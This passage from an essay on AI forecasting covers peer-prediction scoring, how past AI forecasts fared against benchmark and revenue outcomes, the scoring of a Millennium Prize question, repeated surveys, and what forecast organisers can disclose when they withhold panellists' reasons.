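*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this experiment didn't quite test the proposal, because the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, whom the researchers were scoring on real outcomes. With a question about 2050, both groups would be predicting each other's forecasts, and neither could be scored on the outcome in the meantime. Karger and colleagues ran an exercise of that kind, in which two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt, so the exercise demonstrates the method without measuring its accuracy.

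Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three give the same answer, even zero, none of them gains by changing it alone. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and that everyone who does it expects to reach the same answer. The second assumption looks weak for AI, because two groups of careful people in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%.

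Peer prediction also gives people a reason to hide an unusual view. Suppose a panellist believes an event has a 60% chance but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If organisers score her by the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 60% and none for reporting 20%. Yet her view may differ because she knows something the others don't. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss a fact that one panellist has found. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, but a team of four will miss it 66% of the time.

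A small panel should therefore collect each person's own probability first, and score only a separate prediction of what the others will say. The form has to clearly separate the two questions, since LEAP's question about scenario votes confused both forecasters and readers. Even then, the score measures how well a panellist understands her colleagues, which may be useful but does not establish whether she is right about 2050.

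### How forecasts about AI have done so far

Some AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its assessment of their near-term accuracy. Participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Their errors on mathematics, general knowledge and reading probably all arose because language models improved faster than they expected, so these errors count for less than three independent ones would.

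The people in Epoch AI's review, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, did better on benchmarks:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
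| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anybody, but here one confident miss outweighed two fairly good answers.

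The largest miss was on revenue. Epoch AI wondered whether people had misread "annualised revenue", the current rate of sales, as total sales for the year. It could check because 33 of them had left written reasons. Nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell, so misreading probably wasn't the main problem. The survey had also given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many people wrote that revenue would grow two- or threefold, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

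Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, more than most people expected, but AI had reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

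Checking forecasts before their end date makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If an expert in 2025 forecast 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 already shows that the forecast was too low, but no score in 2026 could have shown that it was too high. Forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their misses were more mixed, though the biggest, on Cybench and revenue, were underestimates.

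Todd also explains why the forecasts missed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the older trend and the faster one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a score can go from 10% to 20% in the time it took to go from 2% to 4%. Another forecaster can correct for both mistakes, which would be impossible with only a list of misses.

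### A famous problem falls early

In 2025, experts in LEAP estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%.

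About a year later, an internal OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using roughly 10,000 agents working at once. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

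AI has done what the question asked about, but the question hasn't resolved. LEAP's criteria require credible reports by the Clay Institute either that AI found a solution or that people found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and likely impossible without AI.

That last condition may cause trouble. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, someone could argue that proving the hypothesis didn't require AI. But the criterion covers the AI-assisted part of a particular solution, and Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him.

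The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) allow it to consider a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in December 2026 couldn't win before December 2028. But LEAP's criteria require only reports that a solution has been found and don't mention the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, calling the proof "an announcement of historic significance". The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes his comment to the BBC about the prize, "We haven't decided." If the institute declares in 2027 that the proof is correct but withholds the prize, LEAP's organisers will have to decide whether that counts.

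Their decision will turn the same forecasts for the end of 2027 into very good ones or very bad ones:

| Forecaster | Probability by the end of 2027 | Score if LEAP waits for the prize ("no") | Score if a statement is enough ("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, gave 2% because he had read Clay's rules and concluded that the two-year wait almost ruled out 2027, whatever AI could do. He explained this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview from before the proofs. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the other superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. A reader in December 2026 who saw only the 2% would think he had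 underestimated AI more than anyone else in the table.

The jump from 2% to 40% suggests that the first number reflected something other than AI progress, but readers can't tell from the jump what that was. If LEAP accepts a statement from the institute in 2027, Mayland will have been wrong about how the organisers read their own criteria.

Readers can also use the interview to judge the 40%. The biggest influence on it was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it instead, close to the date Hassabis had suggested. Mayland was therefore right to take the remark seriously as a sign of how close AI was, though it was a poor guide to which company would succeed. Asked how he might be wrong, he said he was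 more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

Other low forecasts came from different reasoning. Murphy and colleagues quote an expert with a background in mathematics who wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all. Another thought there was at most a 60% chance that anyone could ever solve any of the problems. Many, like Mayland, cited the two-year rule. Suppose three experts each gave 10% for 2030, one for each of these reasons. The first should now reconsider their view of AI in general, and an official should be wary of that expert's other forecasts. The second was wrong about the problems, and the third may have nothing to correct.

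Todd calls the 7% "woefully off" and gives a reason of the first kind, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That forecast could still get an excellent score because of the fine print.

### Asking again

Organisers can also learn about a forecaster by repeating a question. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who answered both times, so changes in membership couldn't affect the result. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

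These changes are small overall, but some participants changed their answers considerably. 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. An organiser should ask the participants who moved by more than one level for a reason.

Near-term forecasts went out of date much faster. In the same survey, experts expected the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey opened, to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even careful reasoning written in April would have started from a figure that doubled in under three weeks.

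The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, revised its forecasts in mid-2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

The update also added a method to the group's model, based on how much AI speeds up coding, and each author weighted the three available methods individually. The new forecasts combined all of this. When forecasters change their method and learn new facts at the same time, readers need at least a line saying how much each contributed.

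Asking panellists the same question repeatedly makes it possible to test their forecasts before the outcome is known. Someone who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now, so a good forecaster's changes should average out to about zero over time. If a panellist's probability rises at each of five repeats, she has probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence. A run of real surprises could produce the same pattern, especially in a year like 2026, but the pattern is still a good reason to ask her whether she expects to raise her probability again.

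A repeat also takes only roughly two minutes, because a panellist who knows the question can reread it, enter a number and type one line about what changed. She could do two repeats in the five minutes she would need to write a paragraph in the first session. When a decision depends on one number, a full model is still better, because people can check its inputs separately. But for a panel following several questions over a year or two, a short reason now and two brief repeats are probably more useful than a long rationale that nobody revisits.

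The organisers should hide each panellist's earlier answer until she has entered the new one. Otherwise she may leave the old number in place to save time or look consistent. Once she has entered the new answer, they can show her both answers and ask about any difference.

The expert who gave a 36% chance that software would read most routine chest X-rays by 2040 had said she would change her mind if a regulator let software sign off abnormal scans. Suppose a regulator does so in 2028. If she then says 55%, readers learn how much the decision mattered to her forecast, twelve years before the question resolves. If she still says 36%, she may have already expected the decision, or it may never have mattered much to her forecast, and the organisers can ask her which.

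## What readers can check when the reasons are missing

Unlike the organisers, people who see a panellist's probability in a report or news story usually can't ask her why she changed it, so they have to rely on whatever the organisers published with it. Forecasters disagree about how useful a probability is without reasons.

### The case against bare numbers, and the replies

Dan Schwarz, founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, argued in 2024 that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more than the number, and that most of them never reach anyone else. One of his examples was Good Judgment's report on the views of 50 superforecasters about the origins of COVID-19. Readers learned that the forecasters had used base rates, scientific evidence and geopolitical context, but not which base rates or what evidence.

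Schwarz argues that tournaments leave forecasters little time for each question. A tournament needs dozens of questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so hardly anyone can spend ten hours on a single question, and a spare hour is better spent getting a roughly right answer to another one. Schwarz once spent half a day on a Supreme Court case he considered easy, and his forecast kept improving as he added simple models of how the justices vote.

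He also thinks the problem is worse for AI. When he wrote, Metaculus forecasts about AI had a Brier score of 0.182, compared with 0.11 for the site as a whole and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The AI questions may have been harder, but readers still had less reason to accept the AI forecasts without an explanation.

Researchers have studied when combined forecasts are useful, and Ben Landau-Taylor, of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, argues that forecasts of AGI come nowhere near meeting those conditions. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* had similar doubts about experts' calibration, and asked the organisers for more cruxes and fewer estimates.

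The economist Tyler Cowen wants more than written arguments. He says that if the chance that AI ruins humanity is even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen and submit the model for peer review. Independent referees could then find mistakes before publication. Carlsmith's six premises are a simple model of this kind, so Cowen overstates when he says that nobody has built one.

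Schwarz would bet that the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk would have moved closer together if they had worked from models like Carlsmith's, but nobody has tested this. When superforecasters later gave a probability for each step in Carlsmith's model, their overall forecast was still 1%, against Kokotajlo's 65%. The shared model showed where they and Kokotajlo disagreed but did not bring them much closer.

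FutureSearch sells forecasts that come with visible reasoning, so Schwarz has a commercial interest in his conclusion. A grantmaker who funds forecasting projects replied that written reasons take a lot of work and that bare numbers have several uses. People already trust weather forecasts on their record alone, the grantmaker argued, and they can compare numbers to find out where they disagree and which subjects are worth discussing. Even forecasts from people with no record provide a baseline for noticing when opinion shifts.

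Schwarz accepted that bare numbers were probably most useful for noticing shifts. They were later enough to settle a large bet without anyone having to read a rationale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (2026) reports that Scott Alexander won $250,000 by betting that two years of new evidence would not move polls of superforecasters towards the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The latest poll was about the same as before.

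However, a forecaster can change their probability without changing their mind about how likely the event is. One sceptic cut their probability of AGI to a fifth of its earlier value within a week, but thought AGI no less likely than before. They had been comparing it with the chance of a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election, which they had rounded to 0.1%. A more careful estimate came to 0.02%, so they reduced the AGI figure by the same factor.

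The grantmaker also doubted that long reports such as Carlsmith's are really forecasts. Most of the work in them goes into establishing facts and analysing arguments, and comparatively little into quantifying uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about what the word "forecast" means, but it affects how an organiser should judge a short session. Eight experts can't produce a report like Carlsmith's in ninety minutes, so it's unfair to hold their probabilities to that standard.

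A reader of Astral Codex Ten commented that people are right to distrust forecasters who don't show their work, but that this isn't an argument against the idea of probability.

For questions about AI in 2050, Schwarz is more convincing about accuracy, because no forecaster has the kind of track record that makes a weather forecast trustworthy. The replies are right that a number is still useful as a record of what certain people believed on a certain day, but readers need to know what those people meant and which day it was. In two recent cases, readers could easily have got the meaning or the date wrong.

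### What the superforecasters meant by 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024. In its fifth LEAP survey, published in February 2026, the institute asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

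Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many people who gave early dates had also written that an AI win wouldn't mean much. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. The AI systems and the superforecasters also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

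One respondent added that, with so many systems taking the test every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance. If five systems took it each time, each with an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be about 73%. But another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, and the median of 2028 combines both views.

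The institute called the superforecasters "bullish" in its post, which suggests that they were impressed by AI, but many of them were describing a weakness in the test. The institute does have a good defence. The superforecasters gave the earliest date, and just before calling them bullish, the institute mentioned that people debate the significance of the milestone. A short post has to leave something out, and the full report, published alongside it, described the disagreement at greater length and included the analysis of rationales that Good Judgment drew on.

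According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the superforecasters' score was two years old, and that they had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts.

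The two organisations agree on more than their headlines suggest. The institute listed the age of the human score among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment had acknowledged in an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), that the institute was more open about the test's limits than most people who cite it. Both have something at stake, since the institute runs the test and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts.

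After the July result, the respondent who expected the last improvements to be very hard should probably rethink how good AI forecasters are, while the one who expected a system to pass by luck has little to reconsider. A reader who knows only that the median was 2028 can't tell these two cases apart.

### A forecast with the wrong year on it

*AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani's review for the website AIMultiple, covers about 10,000 predictions. It reports that Samotsvety updated its AGI forecast in January 2026, but the figures it gives are the ones Samotsvety published three years earlier.

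| | Samotsvety's meeting of 21 January 2023 | The "January 2026" update |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 8 | 8 |
| 10% chance of AGI | 2026 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of AGI | 2041 | 2041 |
| 90% chance of AGI | 2164 | 2164 |
| Earlier forecast for comparison | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |

People at a new meeting could have arrived at 2041 again, but a repeat of 2164 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. That year is the average of six people's answers, and it would have changed by more than a year if just one of them had moved their answer by ten years.

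The error also appeared elsewhere and may have spread. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline*, which also cites AIMultiple's review, gives the 10% and 50% years as a January 2026 update. TechBullion (2026) mentions eight forecasters and the same month, and describes a "marked acceleration" since 2022. In fact, the comparison forecast dates from late 2022, so the group moved to earlier dates within a few months at most, before GPT-4 came out. Dilmegani's page still had the wrong year in a version dated 9 November 2026.

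What a forecast's probabilities mean depends on when it was made. In January 2023, a 10% chance by 2026 covered about four years. If the forecast were dated three years later, the same 10% would cover only one year. The 50% figure would mislead in the other direction, because readers would conclude that good forecasters had watched three years of rapid progress without changing their date.

Samotsvety put the date of its meeting near the top of its page, so anyone who went back to the original could find the mistake. In its few lines of reasoning, it also mentioned that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI, which was news in January 2023 and would have been odd to mention three years later. Reasons tend to include details like this, which help readers notice that a forecast is old and which are missing from a reprinted "50% by 2041".

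Knowing when a forecast was made matters most when opinion is changing direction. FutureSearch (2026) tracks well-known people's predictions of when AGI will arrive and found that several moved their predictions later between 2025 and 2026. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch's graphic rounds the date each forecast was made to one of four points, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear as "late 2025". FutureSearch notes the rounding, but someone who copied the graphic without the note could put a person's change of mind in the wrong year.

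### Why organisers keep reasons private

Organisers sometimes have the forecasters' reasons but choose not to publish them. Some clients pay for private explanations, which Schwarz says Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and Samotsvety all provide. Secrecy can also protect the forecasts. Alexander kept the terms of the COVID-19 bet quiet for two years because he didn't want to bias the result.

Employers' secrets are a more serious obstacle for AI panels. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems. Many of their staff see the same systems. An engineer who writes "our next model already does this" may have broken her contract. Her estimate can also reveal a secret, because a competitor who sees it rise from 30% to 90% on a benchmark question in one month can guess why. The organisers can let her skip the question, or include her estimate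 in the combined figure without publishing it separately.

Other reasons are dangerous to publish. Suppose a security expert thinks AI would double a criminal group's chance of deploying malware. To explain this well, the expert would have to identify the step that stops most groups today and describe how AI gets past it, which would help criminals. The estimate alone would be of little use to them. Organisers can show the full explanation to a few trusted reviewers and publish only its general form, such as "AI removes one technical bottleneck". Readers then have to trust the reviewers, because they can't test the argument themselves.

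Experts may also be more candid when their names stay private. The engineer might give her employer's technology a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody can trace the answer to her, and decline to answer otherwise. A professor who has argued for years that AGI is far off can privately forecast it for 2035. Named experts have more reason to check their facts, but also more reason to repeat what they have said before. Some will choose a number that is easy to defend, and others will choose one that attracts attention. On the Clark Center's panels of economists, "uncertain" is probably the safest vote to defend in public, though it may also be what the economist really thinks.

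Nobody knows how large these effects are among AI experts. But anonymity also lets experts be careless or push an agenda without damaging their reputation. A reasonable compromise is to let the organisers, but not the public, know who gave each answer. In Chang's accountability experiment, forecasters answered to the organisers and each other, so experts may not need a public audience to take care.

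When forecasters can choose whether to be named, the named ones may not be representative of the group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the results of three staff members who agreed to share their names alongside their forecasts for 2025. They finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are strong results, but they don't show how any colleagues who stayed anonymous did.

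Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote a reason on a panel of eight. If only one panellist is a radiologist and the fifth forecaster's reason mentions "my department", the rest of the panel will know who wrote it. Organisers can publish the reasons separately from the estimates, as the MIT Delphi study did. It may be better to let each expert edit their own reason before publication, which takes a minute and keeps the reason attached to its estimate. Organisers could also agree to release the full reasons after five years, when details of a then-unreleased model will no longer be sensitive and readers may want to know why a forecast was wrong.

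### What organisers can publish anyway

Staff already have most of the following information by the end of a session. Panellists might need a minute to declare their interests and another to record an objection.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it | Job of a written reason that it partly does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question text | Spot wording that people could take in two ways | Revealing misreadings |
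| Date of the answers | Work out which events the experts knew about | Showing what evidence they had |
| Individual estimates | See splits and outliers that an average hides | Showing where experts disagree |
| Who was invited and who answered | Notice which groups are missing | Helping readers weigh the number |
| Minutes spent | Tell a quick guess from a considered one | Helping readers weigh the number |
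| Material shown to the experts | Look for wrong figures and shared anchors | Showing where the estimates may have started |
| Aggregation rule | Recalculate the combined figure another way | Explaining how the panel's number arose |
| Dissent | Learn who rejected the question or the majority view | Recording objections |
| Conflicts of interest | Consider who gains from a high or low number | Helping readers weigh the number |

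LEAP publishes much of this, and benefited when titotal used its question text to explain the error about vote shares. Samotsvety's single page also covers a good deal, including the definition of AGI, eight separate forecasts and a warning that members with an interest in AI may have been more likely to take part. But the page thanks ten people for discussing the question or submitting forecasts, and doesn't identify the eight who gave numbers. The forecasts are labelled F1 to F9 with no F2, and an outsider can't tell whether somebody withdrew.

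A few facts about the respondents can change how readers interpret a forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of respondents to the survey it reviewed had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%. Readers can therefore treat the forecasts as the views of a group that was mostly fairly new to the field and already worried about AI. The organisers of a small panel could publish the same facts as totals, so that nobody can match them to a person.

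Readers need to know what material a forecaster saw, even when the forecaster is a machine. ForecastBench gave some AI systems the current prices from prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. A reader who didn't know the model had seen the prices might have credited it with good judgement when it had mostly copied them.

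A report can easily disclose when forecasts were made and how they were adjusted. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives separate dates for each AI forecaster and for the experts. One company's system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so an expert may have seen nearly six more weeks of news. The page also shows the experts' original medians next to figures adjusted for their past pessimism, so readers can use either.

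For the question about hospital software, the whole disclosure could be this short:

> What is the probability that, by the end of 2040, software will read most routine chest X-rays in British hospitals with no doctor checking the result? Eight experts gave final answers on 12 March 2027: 5%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 36%, 40%, 45% and 80%. The median is 33%. We invited 14 people, and all three who work for AI companies declined. The experts read the attached two-page briefing. Outside the discussion, they spent a median of nine minutes on the question. One expert thinks the question should allow weekly spot checks. Two of the experts advise firms that sell such software.

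A reader of this note knows that the panel is badly split, that nobody from an AI company took part, and that one possible misreading came up. An official who distrusts the two advisers can ask the organisers for the median without them.

The note doesn't explain why one expert gave 5% and another 80%, so nobody can dispute their reasoning or learn from it. Suppose a regulator lets software sign off abnormal scans in 2028. If the first expert gave 5% because they expected regulators to refuse, that forecast is now far too low, but if they thought hospitals would never pay for the software, they would have little reason to change it. The official can't tell which reason the expert had, and if most hospitals are using the software by 2040, nobody will be able to work out what that expert got wrong.
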